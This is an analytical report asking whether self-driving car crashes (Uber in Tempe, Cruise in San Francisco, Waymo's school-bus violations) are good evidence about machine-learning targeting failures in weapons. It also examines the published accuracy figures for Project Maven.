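# Military reports and self-driving crashes as evidence about learned targeting failures

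## Why have self-driving crashes been used as evidence about weapons?

In machine learning, developers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Makers of self-driving cars use this method to find pedestrians, traffic lights and other vehicles in camera images. Armed forces use it to find tanks in drone video, draw up lists of proposed targets, and steer attack drones over the last stretch of flight. A learned targeting failure occurs when the output of such software leads a force to strike the wrong thing or miss the right one.

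Militaries publish very little about targeting errors made by machine-learning systems. Self-driving cars crash on public streets, often in front of witnesses, and in the United States their operators must report the crashes to a regulator. People who want to know how weapons that rely on machine learning might fail have therefore often drawn on these crashes. A crash used this way is a civilian analogue, a failure of a civilian learned system offered as evidence about weapons. Its value as evidence depends on transfer, the degree to which a finding in one domain supports a conclusion about another.

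### Learned and rule-based software

A rule-based system applies instructions that engineers wrote in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives air defence as an example. Sensors detect an incoming object, and the program triggers the weapon if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. Anyone with the source code can look up the condition that triggered the launch. The outcome can still be terrible, because a friendly aircraft within those ranges would also trigger the weapon.

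Developers of a learned system train it to recognise tanks from example images instead of writing a rule. They usually label each image ("tank", "truck", "neither"), then run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well enough. They then use the program on new images. The program is commonly a neural network, and even its designers may be unable to explain why it gave a particular picture a particular label. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) described an experiment with networks that generally identified objects about as well as people do. The same networks classified pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Scharre worried more about how strange the errors were than how often they occurred, because operators cannot plan for mistakes they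 cannot imagine.

Most real machines combine learned software with hand-written rules. In 2019 the ICRC said that self-driving cars generally used machine learning for vision and hand-written rules for decisions and control. A crash or a bad strike is evidence about learned perception only if the learned part caused it.

### From sensor to action

A self-driving car and a targeting system process data in similar steps. A camera, radar or laser range-finder first takes raw measurements. Detection finds an object in them, and classification assigns it to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "tank". Tracking links the object from one frame to the next, which gives its path and speed. The last step is action, such as braking the car, showing an alert on an analyst's screen or firing a weapon. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If the detector misses an object, the classifier never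 receives it, and if the classifier labels a lorry as a tank, every later step treats it as a tank.

An invented example shows how such a system is scored. A drone photographs a valley, and the software flags 12 objects as tanks. Nobody can score the software without the ground truth, meaning the independently established facts, so a patrol walks the valley and counts 10 tanks. Eight of the 12 flagged objects are real tanks. The other four flags, on two lorries, a shed and a shadow, are false detections, meaning reports of an object that is not there or is of another kind. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system says they are, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of the real items that the system finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

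Developers can trade precision against recall. If they set the software to flag only the objects it scores most highly, it might flag six, all of them tanks, which raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to 60%. The ICRC illustrates both sides of this trade-off with examples from driving. Some cars have braked hard for hazards that did not exist, while in a fatal accident in 2018 a car failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road.

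Precision also depends on how rare the targets are. In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties, most of them friendly, according to figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Suppose a system had caught all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms, so only 9 of its 50 alarms would have been correct, a precision of 18%.

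Now the drone flies over the next valley, where snow covers the ground and the crews have draped their tanks in white netting. There are again 10 tanks and 12 flags, but only three flags are correct, so precision is 25% and recall 30%. The software is the same, but the scene no longer matches the training images as well. Such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, gives the example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. After such a shift, the outputs may look just as confident as before. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the resulting failures both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. An accuracy figure from a test therefore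 applies to the battlefield only to the extent that conditions there resemble those of the test.

### What militaries use it for

Target recognition, which means finding and classifying objects such as tanks in sensor data, is the military task closest to a self-driving car's task of detecting cyclists. The best-known case is the US programme Project Maven.

Target generation means producing lists of people, buildings or sites proposed for attack, a task unlike anything a self-driving car ordinarily does. The alleged Israeli system Lavender reportedly produces such lists of people. The input may be records about a person's life instead of a picture, and the ground truth is much harder to get. A patrol can count tanks, but whether a particular man belonged to an armed group is often disputed even after his death.

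Terminal guidance is the onboard steering of a weapon over the last stretch of flight. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a drone without terminal guidance is lost if jamming cuts its data link in the last kilometre. He says some Ukrainian weapons can keep flying to the target using a trained algorithm and perhaps a library of permitted targets.

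These uses differ in how much they leave to people. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, and a person is supposed to decide. An autonomous weapon, as ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates it, its sensors trigger an attack when they register something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The definition excludes decision-support systems and weapons that only lock on to a target fixed beforehand, so a drone with terminal guidance may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on who or what picked the target. People use these terms more loosely in public debate. Horowitz complains that nobody knows what people mean by "fully autonomous weapons". ABC News' *Nations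 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that UN talks on the subject ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment.

A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. A landmine, for example, selects and engages targets by itself. Machine learning is also used in systems that don't fire weapons, such as decision-support systems, which can consist entirely of neural networks. A 2017 survey that the ICRC cites found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. Either group can provide evidence about learned targeting failures, as long as the software was trained to do its task.

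Having a person review a targeting system's recommendations does not guarantee that errors are caught, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Human review also complicates the evidence, because after a wrong strike on a recommended target, an investigator has to separate the bad recommendation from the reviewer's failure to question it. A short news report seldom gives enough detail to do that.

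### From air defence to driving

The older accidents in the debate about autonomous weapons came largely from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had been involved in failures. The standard example is the US Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as a radar-homing missile. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor that a battery launched at it hit a US Navy F-18 instead (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Many writers thought Patriot was a poor guide to learned systems because it followed written rules. ARI argues that engineers could trace such failures afterwards through the program's logic, while a trained network has no such rule to find and behaves unpredictably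 outside its training conditions. Air defence systems also look for a few kinds of fast object in the sky, whereas militaries want learned systems for streets, fields and tree lines. Self-driving cars looked like a closer comparison because they use neural networks on camera images, operate in cluttered places full of people who do unexpected things, and can kill people when they make mistakes.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, complained that promoters of newer automation, including self-driving cars, treated experience with older systems as irrelevant. His own lessons were about the crews, who trusted the machine too readily, had too little training, and could not stay vigilant through long, uneventful hours. These problems do not depend on whether the software follows rules or learned from examples. Air defence had already supplied evidence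 about human supervision but not about learned perception, so the driving cases filled a narrower gap than the debate sometimes implied.

The comparison with cars began as a thought experiment. A 2015 Defense One essay on autonomous weapons asked readers to imagine self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, where a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. Later writers could cite real crashes. Nautilus moved from a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona to what it considered the more pressing danger of AI designed to kill in war. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* says more cautiously that civilian discussions about the safety of autonomous vehicles "may hold lessons" for their use in armed conflict.

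### Cummings's case for the driving data

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, published the fullest statement of the argument in February 2026. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) argues that because militaries are not open about performance problems with AI on the battlefield, policymakers struggle to know where to draw red lines, or even which issues deserve the most concern. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have produced a large amount of performance data in a setting where errors also injure and kill. The US road safety regulator requires any company that deploys an autonomous vehicle on public roads to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged. Cummings used those reports to sort crashes in San Francisco into failures of perception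 and failures of planning.

She applies the evidence from cars to weapons because both use computer vision, which she calls "a cornerstone of lethal autonomous weapons". She expects weapons that use it to have reliability problems similar to those of the cars. The more troublesome kinds of crash became known only after companies put cars on real streets, so she concludes that militaries that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover some of the weapons' faults. She calls for physical test ranges and shared testing protocols, but not for a ban.

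Self-driving companies disclose more than militaries do, but their openness is limited. Cummings complains that they do not share best practices, unlike commercial aviation, where shared accident reports helped to solve the problems of new automation in the 1990s. The public has a compulsory record of crashes, but not full access to the software and its logs. The ICRC also notes that hacking, spoofing and deliberate deception are less present in peacetime than in war, and considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict for that reason. If that is right, crash data could understate the problems an enemy would cause.

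Cummings also observes that the "vast majority" of AI in weapons systems is still rule-based, although efforts to bring in neural networks are under way. She gives no count, but the ICRC similarly said in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rule-based software. Her argument is therefore mainly a forecast, because data on neural networks in cars are more relevant to the weapons militaries are now building than to most of those they already have. If few weapons contained learned software, that may also help explain, along with secrecy, why direct evidence of learned failures has been scarce. Her remark concerns only AI inside weapons, however. A recognition program on an analyst's screen, or a program that generates target lists, can be fully learned and shape a strike without being part of a weapon.

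### What "less necessary" could mean

Since 2022, journalists, officials and soldiers have described the use of learned targeting in several wars, and some of them have reported targeting errors. Cummings's premise that militaries don't disclose their problems may therefore be weaker now. The driving cases may also be less necessary as evidence, depending on what "necessary" means.

It could mean that the military reports replace the driving cases, so that a writer could delete every reference to cars from an argument about weapons without weakening it. For this to be true, the reports, like the crash data, would have to document wrong outputs that were traced to a learned component and checked against ground truth, in enough cases to reveal a pattern.

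On a weaker reading, the military reports make the argument less dependent on the driving cases. If crashes are the only evidence that learned recognition gets worse when conditions change, a reader who rejects the analogy between cars and weapons can reject the claim. One credible military example makes the claim harder to reject, even if the example gives few details, and the crashes still support it.

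Alternatively, the military reports could change what the driving cases are used for. Once there is direct evidence that a military system has misidentified targets, car crashes are no longer needed to show that this can happen. The crash data could still matter as much as before, because it might help explain how such failures happen, suggest what testers should look for, or show what a proper record of failures looks like. The value of the driving cases can also depend on the claim being made. A single well-documented strike on a misidentified object would establish that learned targeting can fail in war, but it would reveal almost nothing about how often it does.

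## What have self-driving failures established about learned perception?

Self-driving cars log their software's detections many times a second. After a serious crash, investigators can compare that log with camera footage of what was actually on the street. Two crashes involving pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, have unusually full public accounts of this kind.

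### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 44 mph along a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's test operator was behind the wheel but, according to phone records, was streaming a television show. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber and reconstructed the last ten seconds before the crash.

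The sensors detected the woman in good time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, a laser range-finder, 0.4 seconds later. The software then classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path based partly on a typical goal for that class and partly on its tracking history, the positions where the system had already detected it. For instance, the software generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history. If the new class was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software treated it as standing still.

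The woman's class changed repeatedly as she crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
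| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

She was walking from the car's left to its right. Comparing her earlier and later positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software kept discarding the earlier ones. At 4.2 seconds it relabelled her as a vehicle and, with no position history, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had kept that label long enough to build up a short history, but it applied its goal for vehicles and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane with the traffic. Each later change of label except the last reset the prediction to standing still. At 1.5 seconds the software placed her partly in the car's lane, still treated her as stationary, and planned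 to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, that manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also designed the system not to brake at full strength if braking could only make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. These design choices limited the harm from false detections but slowed the car's response to a real person.

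Perception accounts for only part of this failure, and the public record does not establish that the perception was learned. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the classifier's inputs and outputs but not how Uber built it. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) includes the death among those in which others had named computer vision as a contributing factor. That is plausible, since a person walking beside a bicycle resembles two of the classes and a trained classifier might well switch between them. But Uber's engineers chose to discard the tracking history, to make no allowance for jaywalkers and to delay the brakes. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, the wrong labels would have mattered much less.

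Uber's repairs fit this reading. According to the NTSB, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, removed the one-second pause, and stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The result suggests that this failure could be fixed, but it is weak evidence about how the new software would handle other unusual scenes, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, after changing several things at once.

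### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the neighbouring lane, in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. It published the reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports' timelines.

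The perception software worked well at first. It detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the taxi hit her, correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her. The taxi was pulling away from a green light when she entered the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. It kept accelerating while she crossed its lane because a deep-learning model correctly forecast that she would be out of the way in time. But Koopman points out that the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

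She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either of them would enter the taxi's route, but not whether they would hit each other.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. Within a second, the taxi's software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, because it had detected "occupied space" ahead rather than a person, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Distribution shift is a natural explanation for the intermittent tracking, because a tumbling body looks very different from a person walking.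 Outsiders cannot confirm this because redactions cover much of Exponent's description of the perception software.

The taxi's later movement had a different cause. After the impact, a collision-detection program used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which side of the taxi had been hit. The lidar sensors supplying those positions could detect only the woman's raised leg. The resulting track put her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, so the program recorded a side impact. Cruise's rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one but allowed the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

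The taxi moved off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Its left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because her body was making a wheel slip, which triggered a fault state. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent concluded that the lost classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treats everything that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of the pedestrian's location. The harm again came from a combination of a bad track, a wrong map and a written rule that let the taxi move without human approval. Koopman's second paper on the crash, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues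 that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the taxi wait for confirmation from remote staff.

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane, so it would have had to react to her landing instantly. But Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible, and that advice seems sound here.

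Cummings uses the crash as her main example of how badly neural networks handle uncertainty, but her account differs from the published timeline in two places. She writes that the taxi predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead. According to the timeline, the taxi predicted 7.7 seconds ahead that the woman would cross its lane, but did not predict an imminent impact until 0.41 seconds before it happened. She also attributes the dragging to computer vision having no memory, but the taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before it lost her position during a violent event. Her broader complaint, that the taxi did not anticipate danger, is better supported, since Exponent listed the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

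### What companies must report

Crashes like these enter the public record through a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In 2023 the order required Cruise to file a report within a day of the crash and another after ten days. Koopman recounts that both reports left out the dragging. Cruise first mentioned it to the regulator in writing in a third report, on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

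More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that they had not set out to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's later summary of the order, this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

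The order therefore makes it much harder for a company to hide that a crash happened, but the company still writes the account of it. In 2025, NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to file the first report. Independent investigators can correct a misleading account, but they examine only a few crashes closely. Even in Tempe, the NTSB relied on data that Uber had extracted and summarised, and its vehicle automation group included one manager from Uber and one from Volvo. This dependence is hard to avoid when only the manufacturer fully understands the software. However, Uber did replay the sensor data from the moments before the crash when the board asked.

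### Cummings's count of crashes

Cummings relies largely on these company reports to argue that self-driving cars can serve as evidence about weapons. She sorted California's 2023 self-driving crashes into four categories: possible false detections (50%), mistakes after unexpected actions by others (33%), missed detections (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). She treats false and missed detections as perception problems and the rest as planning problems, so by her count perception could account for up to 60% of the crashes.

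Most of that 60% rests on an inference. In the largest category, the self-driving car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. Cummings infers that the car may have detected an obstacle that was not there. She first calls these crashes "possible" false detections, but a few lines later writes that the cars brake because they see a non-existent obstacle.

A car can also brake hard for a real hazard that the driver behind has not noticed, such as a cyclist about to swerve. It can brake for a real object that poses no danger, which would be a mistake in prediction or planning. Or the driver behind may have been following too closely. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to check the sensor log of each crash against video of the road ahead, as the NTSB did in Tempe.

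As support for her inference, Cummings writes that only about 30% of crashes involving human drivers are of this rear-end kind, against 50% for self-driving cars. But these shares don't show how often each is hit from behind over a given distance. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that other vehicles hit them from behind in 30. Over the same distance, other vehicles also hit a self-driving fleet from behind 30 times, but the fleet has only 30 other crashes instead of 70. Its rear-end share is 50%, even though it is hit from behind no more often than human drivers are. A high share can mean that a car brakes strangely, or that it is good at avoiding every other kind of crash. Only a comparison of rear-end crashes per mile could separate these two explanations.

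Uber's older records are another reason for caution. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 25 of them (68%, a higher share than in Cummings's data), another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Yet Uber had built the one-second pause to keep its cars from braking hard at false alarms. If the pause was in place throughout those months, sudden braking at false alarms is unlikely to explain most of the 25, although gentler unnecessary braking might.

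False detections may still be common. Uber added the pause because its engineers were worried about them, and crash reports miss every false detection that happens with nobody close behind. The reports could overstate or understate the problem. The evidence for missed detections is stronger, because a car that drives into a pole has plainly not responded to it. Cummings cites Waymo cars that ran into poles, gates and flooded roads, and explains that lidar cannot measure the depth of water and has trouble with long, thin objects. If only these crashes count as established perception failures, perception's share drops from 60% to 10%.

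The second-largest category, unexpected actions by others, is mostly about prediction. Her leading example is the Cruise crash, in which the car tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Prediction models can also be learned, and Cruise's is the only component in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes that the published investigations clearly identify as a product of deep learning. Crashes in this category are therefore still relevant to learned software, but they don't show that it fails to recognise what is in front of it.

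### Waymo and the school buses

Those figures are from 2023. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now provides much of the evidence about driverless taxis in the United States. Its best-documented recent problem has involved school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

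NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In a later request for information, NHTSA described a Waymo car that passed close to children getting off a bus, turned left across the front of the bus and then drove past the stop arm on the other side. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district complained that one car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

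Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. The NTSB, which is running its own investigation, says it covered 3,067 vehicles. A recall of this kind means a software update. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo said that no collisions resulted and that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. The filing limits the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. If those dates are right, an update introduced the fault into cars that were already carrying passengers.

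Waymo's school-bus violations were probably mistakes in deciding when to go, not failures to detect the bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, and a car that stops for a bus has presumably detected it. Cummings also counts the school-bus cases as planning mistakes. The software may still have recognised the bus but lost track of the lights or the stop arm, and ruling that out would require the logs.

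Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on NHTSA's filing, reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has received no citations over school buses since March, as St-Pierre reports. These statements can both be true, because the later incidents may have been concentrated in the winter, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The inquiry is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

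The school-bus cases also show a gap in the crash-reporting order. If, as Waymo says, none of its cars hit anything while passing a bus, it had no crash to report under the order. The problem came to light because people filmed the cars, schools kept count and journalists wrote about it. A driving error with many witnesses can become public even when no rule requires the company to disclose it.

### Current fleets

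Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to Government Technology. Researchers can use that mileage to calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*), which would be a reduction of about 92%.

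The figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on which human drivers and roads the company uses for comparison. But a difference that large over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance. Driving 100 million miles provides less evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

Even a correct injury rate would not measure how well the perception software works. Cummings notes that every company still relies on remote staff, who interpret difficult scenes for the car or take over the driving, so the rate reflects their work as well as the software's. A cautious car can also misclassify an object without causing harm. Cruise's taxi did not recognise the person in its way, but it still braked, though too late, because it was programmed to assume that an unknown object in its way might be a person. With more distance, the same rule would have prevented the collision.

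The software also keeps changing while the miles add up. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo recall that covered 1,212 vehicles and concerned software from before a release of 7 November 2024. Waymo had moved on to newer versions by the time it filed the recall in May 2025, and another version introduced the school-bus defect that August. A total of 100 million miles therefore combines the records of many versions. It supports a claim about how safely Waymo has operated overall, but a new version can fail in a situation that the previous one handled correctly, and the average will barely change.

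## How accurate is target recognition in Project Maven?

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven, the US military's best-known programme for recognising objects with machine learning, range from 10% to 80%. The people who quote them rarely say which model they mean or what counted as a correct answer. Since 2017 Maven has used recognition models from several companies on drone video and satellite images, over desert, jungle and snow. Waymo's 100 million miles also mix many versions of its software, but the problem is worse for Maven.

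### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes Maven as computer vision that detects, tags and tracks "objects or humans of interest" in images from aircraft, satellites and other sources. The software draws a box around a shape on an analyst's screen and labels it, for example as a person or a vehicle.

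Most of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme, *Project Maven*, in 2026. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she explained that the boxes the early software drew around objects flickered on and off. The software examined each frame of video separately, so it could find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software.

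Google supplied some of the early models but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, then built the display that became the Maven Smart System. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that in 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing the system for targeting, and Maven's developers began training models on satellite images. It also reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the system to send the Ukrainians possible targets, as many as 267 in one day.

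The Smart System is a decision-support system that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that it has about 179 data feeds. Recognition models highlight possible targets in the images, soldiers choose among them, and the software sends a strike request up the chain of command and then to a firing unit.

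By the 2026 war with Iran, the system also included large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots), among them Anthropic's Claude. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps operators work with the system's other modules. Manson likewise says the language models do not find targets in images but speed up the decisions that follow. She told GZERO Media (2026) that they raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

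The recognition and language models are learned, while the map, data connections and approval steps can run on ordinary software. The accuracy figures below cover only the recognition models, so they do not measure how often the whole system proposes a wrong target. Even when the recognition models make no mistake, a wrong target can come from an outdated database entry, as preliminary findings suggest the school in Minab did.

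### The origin of the 84% and 60% figures

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. These are the most widely quoted figures for Maven's accuracy.

Manson has said that her article came out of a 2023 visit to the corps, which gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Smart System. The corps is therefore the most likely source of the 84% and 60% figures, which probably describe models it was using in 2023. No public test report gives the number of images, where they came from, how long the soldiers had to look at them or who established the right answers.

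Other publications left out some of the detail when they repeated the figures. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg article, reports that "in tests" Maven identified "objects" about 60% of the time, although that result was for tanks. The summary mentions that performance drops outside deserts but gives no number for snow, and it doesn't identify the source of the figures, the test or the version of Maven. A reader could easily take 60% for the Pentagon's own measurement of the whole system.

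The comparison with soldiers is also hard to interpret. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to test their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure seems to be such a baseline, but only for one corps and one kind of object. The comparison is fair only if the soldiers and the software saw the same images.

Even if the comparison is fair, the less accurate software could still be worth using, because it can search far more ground. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over an area and analysts have time to examine a fifth of the images. At 84% accuracy, they would find about 17 tanks. Software that searches every image and finds 60% of the tanks would flag 60. If analysts then checked the flags and wrongly rejected 16% of the real tanks, about 50 would remain. Maven's developers made this argument to Manson, saying that ideally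 software would search and people would verify. The argument assumes that "60%" means the software finds 60 of every 100 tanks, and that analysts have time to check everything it flags.

### What "60% accurate" could mean

Suppose a test contains 100 tanks and 900 other objects, such as lorries, sheds and rocks. Two programs each find 60 of the tanks, but the first also flags 9 of the other objects as tanks, and the second flags 90. A third program never flags anything.

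| | 9 false detections | 90 false detections | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks found, out of 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 87% | 40% | None to calculate |
| Share of all 1,000 objects sorted correctly | 95% | 87% | 90% |

Both working programs find 60% of the tanks, so a newspaper could fairly call either of them "60% accurate". But a force that fired at everything they flagged would hit 9 wrong objects with one program and 90 with the other. The bottom row is even less helpful, because the program that does nothing scores higher there than one of the programs that find 60 tanks.

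The 60% could instead be precision. If there are 100 tanks and a program flags 50 objects, 30 of them tanks, its precision is 60% but it misses 70 tanks. Or the testers may have shown the software only pictures of tanks and counted how often it named them correctly, which wouldn't measure false detections. Bloomberg's wording, that soldiers and software identify a tank correctly a certain share of the time, fits recall or this kind of naming test best, but it doesn't show which measure was used.

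Precision also depends on how rare tanks are in the test, as it did for missiles in the Iraq example. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were tanks, and the second program kept the same recall and rate of false detections, its precision would fall from 40% to about 6%.

### The 80% claim from 2017

The oldest public figures are from Maven's first weeks in the field, when the software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80% figure but credits Defense One, so it is not a second measurement.

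The 2017 article's main quoted source, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, oversaw the project and had an interest in presenting it well, but he openly explained why the software needed updating. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from elsewhere in the region, and the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that did not appear in some of the training footage. He considered the first five days of any deployment essential for refining the algorithm. The 80% figure therefore describes software that engineers had just adjusted to one place, and it may not apply to the next.

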